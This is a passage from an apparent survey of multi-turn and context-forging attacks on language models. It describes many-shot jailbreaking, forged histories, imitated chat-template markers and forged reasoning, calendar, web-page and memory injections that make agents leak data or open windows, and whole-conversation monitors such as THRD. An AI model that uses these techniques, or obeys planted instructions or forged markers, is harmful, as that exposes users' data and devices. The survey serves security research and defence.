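| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

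A tester who tried 20 questions with one example and 20 more with four would probably see no successes either time, even though the probability of success had risen more than fiftyfold. The researchers measured probabilities as well as counting successes because the probability curve can reveal a weakness before any attack works.

They could also use it to describe what safety training does. Ordinary safety training and training on short versions of the attack both raised $C$ but didn't reduce $\alpha$. If training doubled $C$ to 16 in the made-up example, the attacker would need 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 37%. This could be enough to protect a model with a small context window, but a larger window would let the attacker add the extra examples. In tests on Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, the larger ones tended to have a higher $\alpha$, so they learned the harmful pattern from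 fewer examples.

In-context learning on harmless tasks also follows a power law, and Anthropic's research summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, treats the attack as a special case of in-context learning. The similar curves suggest a shared mechanism but don't prove it. If there is one, suppressing the attack may also weaken in-context learning, which users depend on whenever they give a model examples to follow.

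The examples do not have to match the subject of the final question. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content, examples from a wide range of other harmful categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone failed. An attacker therefore does not need to already have the kind of material they want.

The forged messages also don't need to be in a particular order, and Anil and colleagues shuffled theirs. Order mattered more in the real conversations that *SoK* tested, where an early refusal could stay in the history. A forged history contains no refusals unless the attacker writes them.

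The plain version of the attack requires API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai don't let users insert false exchanges. But a long invented dialogue pasted into an ordinary chat window could still have some effect. The researchers tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the starting height of the curve but barely affected its slope, and seemed to make the attack slightly more effective. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly found that moving a Crescendo history into one user message made little difference. Neither team tested a pasted dialogue on a consumer product.

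A separate group within the original team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using HarmBench, and got consistent results. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later found the same power law on Llama 3.1 8B. This makes the relation more credible, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. The values of $C$, $\alpha$ and $K$ differ between models, so the old curves can't predict how many examples an attack on a 2026 model would need. The larger context window of a 2026 model has room for more examples, but better safety training may have raised the number needed.

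### Comparing forged and real conversations

*SoK* excludes single prompts with invented dialogue, so it doesn't count the Context Compliance Attack or many-shot jailbreaking as multi-turn jailbreaks, although both show the model a conversation with several turns. Microsoft's toolkit also classifies the Context Compliance Attack as single-turn, because the attack sends only one request.

Mixing forging and steering attacks would make success rates hard to interpret. The Context Compliance Attack, which uses forging, completed nine of ten tasks on GPT-4o, while Crescendo, which uses steering, succeeded on 78.6% of requests to the same model in *MT-JailBench*. These results don't show that forging works better, because the two tests used different requests, budgets and judges.

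Even with identical tasks and judges, the two rates would measure different weaknesses. Crescendo's rate depends on how often the model goes along with each step, so a model that learns to refuse earlier will lower it. Earlier refusals make no difference to a forger, who skips those steps. A provider that stopped accepting forged replies would block the Context Compliance Attack without affecting Crescendo. The rates also apply to different products, so a high rate for forged histories is weak evidence of the risk from people who use an ordinary chat window.

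Some attacks combine a real conversation with forged messages. In *GRAF* (2025), the attacker talks to the target but edits its replies before they go back into the history. A helper model removes safety warnings and rewrites what remains, and the attacker drops any exchange that still ends in a refusal. The reasoning is that a warning in the history makes the target more likely to refuse the next request. *SoK* counts GRAF as multi-turn, presumably because the target answers several messages. But GRAF requires the same control over the history as the Context Compliance Attack, so a reader who sees GRAF and Crescendo in the same table could wrongly assume that both work in any chat window.

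### Text that imitates the markers between speakers

In the remaining form of forgery, an attacker with no control over the history writes text that imitates the markers between speakers in the model's input, and leaves it on a web page or in a message that an agent will read.

Developers train models to give the most authority to system instructions, then to the user, then to the model's own earlier replies, and the least to tool results. Suppose the recipe page with the olive-oil advertisement also contained a fake copy of the marker that opens a user's message. Unless the application removed the fake marker first, the model might treat the request to recommend the oil as if the cook had typed it.

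*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this on agents with two sets of simulated tasks. InjecAgent covers direct harm and data theft, and AgentDojo covers work in Slack, travel booking and banking. The attacker could change only what a tool returned and knew neither the user's request nor the agent's instructions. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step of the planted task.

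The researchers planted either a bare instruction or an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agree to the same action. They tried each with and without imitation markers. These are the average success rates across six models with publicly known markers, in per cent:

| Planted text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, no markers | 15.1 | 5.2 |
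| Instruction with markers | 45.9 | 32.1 |
| Conversation, no markers | 7.7 | 20.0 |
| Conversation with markers | 52.3 | 39.0 |

The markers made a large difference in every comparison. The effect of the invented conversation was less consistent. Without markers, it did worse than a bare instruction on InjecAgent and better on AgentDojo. With markers, it raised the average on both but did worse than the marked instruction on some models, including Kimi K2.

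The clearest evidence that the markers matter comes from GLM-4.5. On InjecAgent, it followed the planted instruction in 57.2% of cases when the text imitated its own markers, but in no more than 0.3% when the same text used the markers of any of six other models. On the same test, even its own markers had little effect on Grok-2. Chang, Jun and Lee suggest that Grok-2's real markers are less distinct and so carry less authority.

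Labels had little effect in the jailbreak experiments with Crescendo and many-shot prompts, where the text already came from the user, whom the model is supposed to answer. But an agent is supposed to ignore instructions in a tool result, so a marker that makes those instructions look like the user's gives them more authority.

Companies don't publish the markers for many closed models, but keeping them secret provides limited protection. The researchers tried seven sets of markers from open models on three closed ones. With whichever set worked best, the attack success rate on InjecAgent rose from 9.6% to 31.7% on GPT-4o, from 2.3% to 50.9% on Grok-3 and from 1.4% to 27.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who picked a set at random would do worse, since the averages over all seven were 12.6%, 20.1% and 14.4%, respectively.

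A successful attack often also disrupted the user's own task. With the marked instruction in place, Kimi K2 completed 35.0% of legitimate AgentDojo tasks, down from 71.5%. A user might notice the unfinished task, but by then the agent may already have sent the money or the data.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested some newer ones against a related forgery, in which the attacker imitates the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In a standard chat setting with 313 harmful requests, plain requests and ordinary jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning that justified compliance succeeded between 17% and 52% of the time on models in the GPT-5 series, and more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and OpenAI's open models.

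In the same paper, agents also read a web page containing a hidden, fake user command to send out secrets. The command succeeded in 0–2% of cases on all but one model, where the rate was 26%. When the page also included forged reasoning in favour of obeying, the success rate rose to 56–70% on every model tested.

An attacker can use either kind of imitation against an agent without an API key or access to the stored thread. They only need to put text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. Keeping the history on a server doesn't prevent this, because the agent's own software adds the page to the thread as a genuine tool result.

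## Planting instructions in another person's thread

An attacker can get an instruction into another person's thread by logging in as that person, or by leaving text where the person's assistant will read it. Security researchers have demonstrated both methods on widely used products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The five main demonstrations include videos, screenshots or step-by-step accounts of successful attacks, but no measured success rates. They show only that each attack was possible on a particular product at a particular time, not how many attempts failed before it worked.

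### Stolen logins

With each request, a chat application sends the provider a login token, a string of characters that proves which user is logged in. In *AIKatz*, Kupchik (2025), of the security company Lumia, showed how an attacker can steal and use this token in the desktop versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three are web applications that run on the Chromium browser, which leaves the token in memory that other programs can read. An attacker who already has a program running on the victim's machine can copy the token and pose as the victim.

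A stolen API key may not give access to any stored conversations, but a login token gives access to the threads the user can see in the application. The attacker can read them, delete them or add messages to them. Kupchik added a message to a live Copilot conversation that told the model to say the opposite of whatever the user asked for. When the user asked for the capital of France, Copilot answered London. It also said that an external instruction had compelled this answer, which an attentive user would surely notice. Kupchik had to word the planted message in business terms because Copilot ends conversations that don't seem work-related.

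The same attack mostly fails on ChatGPT and Claude because of how they order messages. Each new message includes a reference to the earlier message it follows, and Kupchik infers that the provider stores the conversation as a tree. Suppose an attacker adds a seventh message to a six-message conversation, and the model replies. The victim's application loaded the conversation before this happened, so it attaches the victim's next message to the sixth. The provider builds the model's input from the first six messages and the victim's new one, and the attacker's message is left out because it is on a different branch. Users rely on the same kind of branching when they edit a message to get rid of a refusal.

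Kupchik got around this with the memory feature. He sent a message that asked the model to remember an instruction, then replaced that message with the user's original one. The thread looked almost unchanged, but the instruction stayed in memory and could affect later conversations. So AIKatz demonstrated thread poisoning on Copilot and memory poisoning on the other two products.

All three companies declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. Microsoft replied that the attacker's program runs under the victim's own account and so crosses no security boundary. Anthropic's bug-reporting service closed the report because the attack was local. OpenAI was interested at first but decided that the problem was in the design of Windows and that Microsoft should fix it. Kupchik then looked for a way to cross from one user's account to another's, and found that Claude's desktop application tries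 to load a missing file that belongs to Intel's graphics driver. On some shared computers, one user could supply a malicious file that would run inside another user's copy of Claude. Intel closed that report as a duplicate of one from December 2023.

The companies have a point, since someone who can run programs under the victim's account can usually also read the victim's files and record keystrokes. AIKatz is more of a risk as a second step, for an attacker who has already broken in and wants to read or influence the victim's conversations. MITRE based several new ATLAS entries on the attack, including the one on manipulating chat histories. Lumia Security's *The Space Race* later applied the technique to Antigravity, a Google application for programmers.

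### Calendar invitations to Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They needed only the victim's email address. In most of the demonstrations, they sent a calendar invitation with the instruction in its title. In others, they put the instruction in the subject line of an email. They used only their own accounts.

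The attack begins when the invitation appears in the victim's calendar. Google Calendar can show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. The attack is easiest under the first setting, which is the default, and Nassi and colleagues expect that most people keep it. They point out that some likely attackers, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, are already known senders.

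The attack takes effect only when the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. A specialised calendar agent then reads the event titles and passes them to the orchestrator, the central model that plans the work and responds to the user. Google had tried to isolate these components by keeping each agent's working context private and allowing only the orchestrator to start another agent. But the orchestrator needed the list of events to answer the user, and that list included the planted title.

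Many of the titles contained instructions for Gemini to wait for an ordinary word from the user, such as "thanks", before acting. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the orchestrator followed the instruction and, in one demonstration, had the smart-home agent open the windows. The attacker's text entered the history at turn $t$, along with the calendar results, and changed the reply at turn $t+1$, even though $q_{t+1}$ was only a thank-you.

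This delay makes the attack a brief form of thread poisoning. Nassi and colleagues call it short-term context poisoning because it affects a single session and usually aims at a single action. For the spam demonstration, they wrote a title with an instruction for Gemini to advertise a crowdfunding project in every later reply, and their screenshots show one such advertisement. Opening a new chat removes the poisoned thread, but the invitation stays in the calendar, so the instruction can enter the new thread as soon as the user asks about the same week.

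Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and rate the risk of each:

| Scenario | Evidence | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or abusive replies | Demonstrated | Moderate | High |
| Spam | Demonstrated | Minor | Medium |
| Phishing | Inferred from the spam attack | Critical | Very high |
| Disinformation through stored memory | Earlier blog post by another researcher | Negligible | Low |
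| Deleting or adding calendar events | Demonstrated | Minor | Medium |
| Opening windows | Demonstrated | Critical | Critical |
| Turning on a boiler | Demonstrated | Moderate | High |
| Switching lights on or off | Demonstrated | Moderate | High |
| Downloading a file to the phone | Demonstrated | Minor | Medium |
| Locating the user | Demonstrated | Moderate | High |
| Streaming video of the user | Demonstrated | Critical | Critical |
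| Stealing meeting details | Demonstrated | Severe | Very high |
| Stealing emails | Demonstrated | Critical | Critical |
| A self-spreading worm | Inferred from the email attack | Critical | Critical |

The attacks on phone applications worked only on Android, where Gemini could open the web browser or Zoom. To steal meeting details, the researchers used two invitations. The first made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the second made it open that address when the user said thanks. The attacker's server received six meeting titles. In the email demonstration, it received the subject line of one message. The "critical" rating for stealing emails therefore reflects that the researchers think an attacker could take more than they did.

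*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) uses the video attack to illustrate how prompt injections have come to resemble malware that works in stages. The attack enters through the invitation, the planted text gets Gemini to take on a new role, and Gemini then starts the video call.

### How the Gemini ratings work

Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They score each scenario's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact, and the highest of the four becomes its overall impact. Opening the windows, for example, has a "critical" overall impact because it scores "severe" for safety (a burglar might climb in) and "critical" for privacy (someone might photograph the user through the opening).

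The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each on a scale from 0 to 3, where higher means easier for the attacker. An ordinary laptop is enough (3), the attacker needs about the skills of a computing graduate (2), and the attack is possible at any time (3). The attacker must know an email address (2), preparation takes less than a day (3), and the victim only has to do something routine (2). This gives

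$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5,$$

and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". Phishing gets 0 for the last factor, because the victim must also type in a password or card number. Its average is about 2.2, which counts as "likely". A table then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating. A very likely attack with moderate impact is a high risk, for instance, and one with critical impact is a critical risk.

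None of the six factors measures how often Gemini follows the planted instruction. "Very likely" here means that the attack is easy to try, so an attack that failed nine times out of ten would get the same score of 2.5.

Even a low success rate could do a lot of harm, because an attacker can send the same invitation to many people with almost no extra effort. If 1% of 10,000 invitations worked, there would be 100 victims. The missing success rate matters more to someone judging the risk of connecting Gemini to their own calendar.

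Nassi and colleagues say that 73% of the threats carry a high-to-critical risk, but only ten of the 14 they list do, which is 71%. They may have counted the video attack twice, once by calendar and once by email, since 11 out of 15 is 73%. They also rate the impact of disinformation "minor" in one place and "negligible" in another, and a "minor" rating would raise its risk from low to medium. These slips hardly change the overall result. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about how bad and how easy each attack would be, so the percentage isn't a measurement.

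The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In June, it said it had deployed several defences for all users. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent the company videos of the attacks, and thanked them for helping to shut down a new kind of attack. The assistants ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, so the demonstrations are limited evidence of how current models would respond to the same invitations.

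### Conversation injection in ChatGPT

OpenAI also separated the component that reads outside material from the one that has the user's data. ChatGPT passed the job of opening web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's conversation or memories. *HackedGPT* (2025), a report by the security company Tenable, describes an attack that got past this separation.

The attacker posts a comment under a blog article, and the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise the article. SearchGPT reads the comment and follows its instructions to end the summary with another instruction, meant for ChatGPT. The summary becomes part of ChatGPT's side of the conversation. When the victim sends another message, ChatGPT reads the whole thread and follows the planted instruction. Tenable calls this Conversation Injection.

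In a demonstration on ChatGPT with GPT-5, the planted instruction made ChatGPT include images in its reply. The images' web addresses encoded private information about the user, so the attacker's server received that information when the user's browser loaded the images. The instruction would normally have been visible at the end of the summary, but the researchers found a display bug that hid it from the user while ChatGPT could still read it.

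OpenAI's own system writes the planted message and adds it to the thread, so the attacker never edits the stored history directly, unlike someone who forges a reply through an API. The result is similar, though, because ChatGPT treats the attacker's text as its own earlier output.

The Gemini and ChatGPT attacks succeeded for much the same reason. Both companies limited what the reading component could see and do, but its output had to reach the main model to be useful, and that output included the attacker's instruction.

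Tenable's team also found an easier method. A link to ChatGPT could contain a message that ChatGPT submitted automatically when someone clicked the link, so a single click could start a thread with the attacker's words in the user's first message. Tenable reported this to OpenAI on 15 April 2025, and according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, OpenAI then added protections against automatic submission.

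OpenAI also fixed some of the other problems, but in November 2025 Tenable said that several of its attacks, developed mostly on GPT-4o, still worked with GPT-5. Tenable describes ChatGPT as extremely susceptible to prompt injection while browsing, which suggests that the attacks worked often, but it doesn't report how many times they succeeded.

### Resuming and trimming a thread

Conversation Injection lasts only as long as the conversation. How long that is depends on how the application rebuilds $H$ from the stored messages.

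Some developers store and reload threads with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) examines a LangChain buffer that holds the conversation and supplies it to each new run of the model. If an attacker plants a false preference in the buffer in the first turn, such as a rule to always recommend a certain product, every later run that reads the buffer inherits it. Whether the preference survives when the program restarts depends on where the developer stores the buffer. This conclusion is based on how LangChain works, not on a real incident.

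A long thread eventually pushes the instruction out. Suppose the context window holds $W$ tokens, the system instructions take up $s$, and an average turn takes up $c$. If the application deletes the oldest messages first, an instruction from the first turn stays in the input for roughly

$$n \approx \frac{W - s}{c}$$

turns. With 2,000 tokens of system instructions and 1,000 per turn, that is about six turns for a window of 8,000 tokens and nearly 200 for a window of 200,000. Most chats are over long before 200 turns, so with a large window the instruction could easily remain for the whole conversation.

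A planted instruction may stop working even while it remains in the input. In the replay experiments with multi-turn jailbreaks, much of the effect came from the most recent messages, so an instruction from 100 turns ago may have little influence left. A proper test would measure $F(k)$, the share of trials in which the model still follows the planted instruction $k$ turns later. None of the five demonstrations reports $F(k)$ for any $k$. Those on Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT show an effect within a turn or so of the injection, which is much shorter than the "remainder of the thread" in MITRE's definition.

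The effect could also outlast the instruction. If Gemini has recommended the crowdfunding project in 20 replies, those replies are still in the thread after the planted title has dropped out, and a model that tends to continue as it began may well recommend the project again. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), which is about toxic language in discussions between AI agents, distinguishes between toxic text that persists in the transcript, text that persists in a compressed memory, and a model's habit of matching the tone of the conversation. Deleting the original message would not change that habit.

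### Session summaries in Amazon Bedrock

An application can also have a model summarise old messages instead of deleting them. The summary might leave out the planted instruction, report it neutrally ("the page contained a request to recommend a product"), or restate it as something the user wants. The last is the worst outcome for the user, because the summary then hides where the instruction came from.

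Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deliberately produced this outcome on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that businesses use to build agents. If a business turns on the memory feature, a model summarizes each session when it ends. Bedrock inserts the summary into the agent's system instructions in later sessions, and developers can choose to keep it for up to 365 days.

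Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the standard instructions for summaries, and the researchers left Bedrock's optional filters against prompt injection off. The attacker had no access to the system and only needed to persuade the user to give the assistant a link. The linked page contained hidden text aimed at the model that would later write the summary.

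During that session, the assistant behaved normally. It left the hidden text out of its reply because the text had nothing to do with the user's question. But the web page was now in the thread, which the summarising model received at the end of the session. The hidden text imitated the markers that showed this model where the conversation started and stopped, so part of the text appeared to be outside the conversation, among the model's own instructions. The model wrote the attacker's instruction into the summary as though it were one of the session's goals.

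A few days later, the user returned to book another trip. The assistant booked it correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server without telling the user.

Let $H$ be the first session's thread, $I_0$ the developer's system instructions and $I_{\text{sum}}$ the instructions for writing summaries. In simplified form, the two steps are

$$S \sim M(\cdot \mid I_{\text{sum}}, H), \qquad H'_0 = I_0 \oplus S,$$

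where $S$ is the summary and $H'_0$ is the starting history of the next session. The attacker's text entered $H$ as a tool result, the kind of text that models learn to trust least. It reached $H'_0$ as part of the system instructions, which they learn to trust most. Nobody who controlled the agent decided to give it that authority. The summary simply carried it from one place to the other.

Two details of Amazon's standard summary instructions may have helped the attack. The instructions tell the model never to forget any detail of the conversation, so it may be less likely to leave out a strange instruction from a web page. They also include earlier summaries as background, so a planted instruction might pass from one summary to the next. Unit 42 didn't test the effect of either detail.

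Unit 42 stresses that any agent that mixes outside text with its instructions runs a similar risk, not just agents built on Bedrock. Amazon replied that customers can easily prevent the attack by turning on Bedrock's protections, and Unit 42 agrees that these protections can stop the version it demonstrated. The experiment shows that the attack can work on a minimally protected agent, but not how often the summarising model would copy such an instruction or whether a rewritten page would get past the filters.

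### OpenClaw's configuration file

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer, where it can manage a calendar, browse the web and run commands. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (2026), McCauley, Schulz and colleagues from the security company HiddenLayer took it over through a web page.

The attack started when a user asked OpenClaw to summarise the page. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, the victim had mistaken the researchers' web address for an official OpenClaw one. The page contained hidden instructions and text written to look like OpenClaw's own reasoning. OpenClaw then downloaded and ran the attackers' script without asking the user for permission.

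The attackers could already run any command on the computer. They used the script to add instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, a file that lists tasks for OpenClaw to carry out every 30 minutes. OpenClaw also copies the file into the system instructions of each new chat. From then on, OpenClaw regularly checked the attackers' server for new tasks and performed them. In one test, it sent the attackers the user's API keys and tokens, which it kept in an unencrypted file.

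Once the instructions were in the file, OpenClaw would have followed them even if the user had deleted the original thread. In a smaller demonstration, the same researchers used a planted instruction to change OpenClaw's stored memories, and it then wrote only in capital letters in every chat. That change was obvious and fairly harmless, but users might not have noticed a subtler one.

MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw soon afterwards and found that it stored web page text, user commands and output from third-party add-ons in the same way, without recording how much to trust each one or when to delete it. McCauley and colleagues do not report a success rate for this attack or a response to it from OpenClaw's developers.

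These demonstrations fall into three groups, depending on where the planted instruction ends up:

| Location of the instruction | What it can affect | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| One thread | The rest of that conversation | Copilot in AIKatz, the Gemini invitations, Conversation Injection in ChatGPT |
| Stored memory or a session summary | The same user's later conversations | ChatGPT and Claude in AIKatz, Tenable's memory attack on ChatGPT, Unit 42's travel assistant |
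| A configuration file | Every new session with the agent, and its scheduled tasks | HEARTBEAT.md in OpenClaw |

Thread poisoning becomes memory poisoning when the application saves the instruction and loads it into new threads, and configuration poisoning when the instruction changes the agent's own set-up. In practice, thread poisoning often leads to one of the other two. Using much the same technique, Tenable's researchers got ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to save to its memory an instruction that made it leak private data in every later conversation.

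The two case studies that ATLAS links to Thread fit its definition only loosely. AIKatz changed a live thread on only one of its three products, and in the OpenClaw case the lasting effect came from a file outside the thread. Both show that attackers can put instructions into a conversation, but they are much weaker evidence that an instruction stored only in the thread keeps working through a long conversation.

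### Shared threads

An instruction planted in a shared thread, such as the Slack channel in MITRE's example, could affect everyone who uses the agent, rather than the one person affected in a private thread. MITRE cites no experiment for the example, but there are good reasons to think it could happen.

Suppose a sales team shares an agent in a channel, and one member tells it to recommend a certain supplier whenever anyone asks for a quote. The next day, a colleague asks for three quotes. If the application includes the earlier message in $H$, the agent may put that supplier first, and the colleague may never connect the answer with that message.

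Blocking all influence between users would also block legitimate instructions. If the team's manager tells the agent to give every price in euros, everyone will expect it to do so for the whole channel. The agent therefore needs information about who may set rules for whom, and the thread may not contain it in a form the model can use.

*LivePI* (2026), a test of prompt injection on working agents, found that attacks through group chats in OpenClaw succeeded at a high rate, and traced part of the reason to OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw labels text from a tool as a tool result, but it labels a message from anyone in a group chat as "user", the same label it gives its owner's messages. A check outside the model reserves some tools for the owner, but *LivePI* concluded that this isn't enough, because other group members can still influence what the model decides to do.

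Most of the information that distinguishes an owner from a stranger is therefore lost before the model reads the thread, which explains why the agent might obey a stranger once. In MITRE's example, the message must also change how the agent treats other people later. To test that, researchers could plant a message in only some shared threads, have different users make the same ordinary requests in all of them, and compare the replies as the conversations grow.

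An attacker doesn't always need to post a message. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24764*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in how OpenClaw connected to Slack. Up to version 2026.2.2, OpenClaw could copy a channel's topic or description into the system instructions, so anyone able to edit the topic could write text that the model would give more weight than an ordinary message. The entry rates the flaw as low severity and lists no known exploitation, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in the next version. They later fixed a different problem, reported in Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, that let attackers hide instructions inside messages where the victim couldn't see them.

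*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that most models learn from conversations with a single user and don't learn to keep track of who may see what, which is a weakness in shared threads. It cites an experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models that summarised meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when instructed to protect it. It also cites evidence that models get worse at withholding information as a conversation grows. These experiments involved accidental leaks and no attacker, but the same weakness may also cause models to lose track of whose instructions they should follow.

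*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests models in a more careful arrangement, where each user has a private session and the agent decides what to copy into a shared context. This keeps each user's messages out of the others' threads by default. But the agent's decision about what to copy is an obvious target, because a planted instruction copied into the shared context reaches every user.

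The participants in a shared thread can also be other AI agents. In AutoGen, a toolkit for building groups of agents, all the agents in a group chat read the same history. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an instruction planted early in that history would reach every agent for as long as the conversation lasts. The paper infers this risk from the design and doesn't report a measurement of it.

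According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a jailbreak could spread through simulated populations of up to a million agents. The agents used LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that reads images as well as text. They chatted in random pairs, and the attack passed from one private conversation to another. In a Slack channel, everyone reads the same thread, so a planted message doesn't need to copy itself to reach them.

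## Defences that watch or train for the whole conversation

A filter that reads one message at a time can easily miss the film bot's second user, who learns the ending by asking four innocent-looking questions. Developers have responded with monitors that follow the whole conversation and by training models on examples that last several turns. In tests, some of these defences cut the success rate of well-known attacks to a few per cent, while others barely changed it. Most of the tests used attacks that predated the defence.

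### Observation scope

*SoK* classifies monitors by observation scope, meaning how much they can inspect: one turn, one whole thread, or several threads that the monitor can link. If a user asks the film bot for the killer's name, a monitor can detect the attempt from that message alone. The gradual approach through the porter and his sister looks suspicious only in the thread as a whole. If the user spreads her questions over three threads, a monitor has to link all three.

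The review matches these scopes to the ways of organising an attack:

| How the attack works | Scope a monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed strategy prepared in advance | One turn |
| Escalates gradually | One whole thread |
| Has a language model revise the strategy | One whole thread |
| Explores several branches | Linked threads |
| Splits the goal across threads | Linked threads |

These labels describe parts of an attack, and one attack can have several. Crescendo, for instance, appears under "one turn" because it adjusts to feedback and under "one whole thread" because it escalates.

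A monitor usually needs less context to catch an attack at the end than at the beginning. Once the bot describes the murder, a filter given the secret can detect it from that reply alone. Earlier turns help a monitor intervene sooner or interpret a reply that makes little sense without the question.

A monitor's detection rate means little unless the test also records when the warning came, because a warning can come too early or too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) discusses an agent conversation in which the harm is already complete by message 71, so a warning there is too late. Warnings at message 25 and around message 68 deserve credit, but one at message 1 would interrupt the agent far too early. The benchmark therefore marks the agent's first message that commits to the harmful goal and the first tool call at or after that message.

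### Accumulated risk scores

The simplest way to follow a conversation is to score each turn for risk and keep a running total. If $s_t$ is the risk score of turn $t$, the total might be

$$C_t = \lambda C_{t-1} + s_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old turns count for less. The monitor steps in when either a single score or the total passes a threshold.

*HRGuard* (2026), a system for conversations about manipulation in relationships, uses thresholds of 5 for a single turn and 6 for the total, with a decay factor of 0.85. Under the simplified rule above, four turns that each score 2 would give totals of 2, 3.7, 5.1 and 6.4. The monitor would step in on the fourth turn, although no single turn came near 5. However, a harmless conversation on a delicate subject that scored 1 at every turn would also pass the threshold for the total on turn 15.

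With one of the judges in the HRGuard tests, the share of harmful replies fell from 34.76% to 1.30%. But versions that used the score for each turn, the running total, or both intervened at similar points, most often on the second turn. The running total therefore added little in these tests, probably because the conversations became risky quickly.

*THRD* combines the current turn with the history in a more elaborate way. It needs no extra training because it instructs an existing language model to do three separate jobs. The model scores the user's new message from 1 to 5, judges whether the conversation so far is heading towards harm, and checks whether the latest reply to the user could help someone do harm. THRD skips the last check when the risk seems low.

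The score for turn $t$ is

$$F_t = R_t + \left(1 - \frac{R_t - 1}{4}\right)\Omega_{t-1},$$

where $R_t$ is the score for the new message and $\Omega_{t-1}$ combines the two judgements about the conversation up to the previous turn. The history counts in full when the new message scores 1 and not at all when it scores 5, since a message that bad needs no further evidence. THRD adds a penalty if the risk has not fallen over the last few turns. Up to 2.0, the model answers normally. Between 2.0 and 3.5, it answers with extra caution, and above 3.5 it refuses.

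Suppose the earlier turns look suspicious and $\Omega_{t-1}$ is 2.4, a made-up value. A message that scores 2 then gets a total of $2 + 0.75 \times 2.4 = 3.8$, and the model refuses. The same message at the start of a new thread would total only 2 and get a normal answer.

After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the thread. This stops attackers who try to recover with a gentler follow-up, but one mistaken refusal also ends an innocent user's conversation.

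The THRD team tested THRD on two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They compared it with PROACT and SAGE, two defences for single messages, which they applied separately at each turn. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests, in per cent. The last two rows show how often the models refused harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

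| Test | No added defence | PROACT | SAGE | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming on Qwen | 100 | 63.5 | 86.2 | 4.0 |
| X-Teaming on Llama | 86.7 | 47.4 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| Tempest on Qwen | 84.3 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Tempest on Llama | 84.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Harmless prompts refused, Qwen | 9.6 | 19.7 | 61.2 | 12.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused, Llama | 16.0 | 16.8 | 99.6 | 18.8 |

THRD did best against both attacks and raised false refusals by only 2.8 percentage points on each model. It lowered scores on general-knowledge and school-mathematics tests by at most 1.5 points. SAGE stopped many attacks on Llama, but it refused almost every harmless prompt.

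Reading the conversation history helped THRD stop attacks. X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1% without the part of THRD that reads earlier turns, and to 25.4% without the part that scores the new message. THRD's first refusal of X-Teaming came on the opening message in only 18.0% of cases on Qwen and 29.1% on Llama, and usually came on the second turn.

The Tempest results are harder to reconcile with *SoK*, which lists Tempest among the attacks that require linked threads. THRD watches one thread at a time and still cut Tempest's success to 2.1% or less, and PROACT and SAGE did well without using any history. A defence may need to link threads to discover that someone is running a coordinated search, but it can block Tempest's branches one by one because each still pursues the whole forbidden goal. Attacks that split the goal can't be blocked this way, and THRD's tests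 didn't include any.

THRD also adds a lot of delay. On a single consumer graphics card, its checks took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama, and most of that time was spent on the history. Few people would accept such a wait in an ordinary chat, though a large provider could use faster hardware.

### Deciding at each turn

Some monitors decide whether to block each turn without keeping a running total. Developers can write the rules for this decision or train a model to make it.

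Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. SpecGuard first turns the conversation into simple facts, such as "the user has set a harmful goal" or "the assistant has given procedural detail". It then checks these facts against ten forbidden patterns, four within a single turn and six across neighbouring turns. A pattern might have the form

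$$\mathbf{F}(p \wedge \mathbf{X}q),$$

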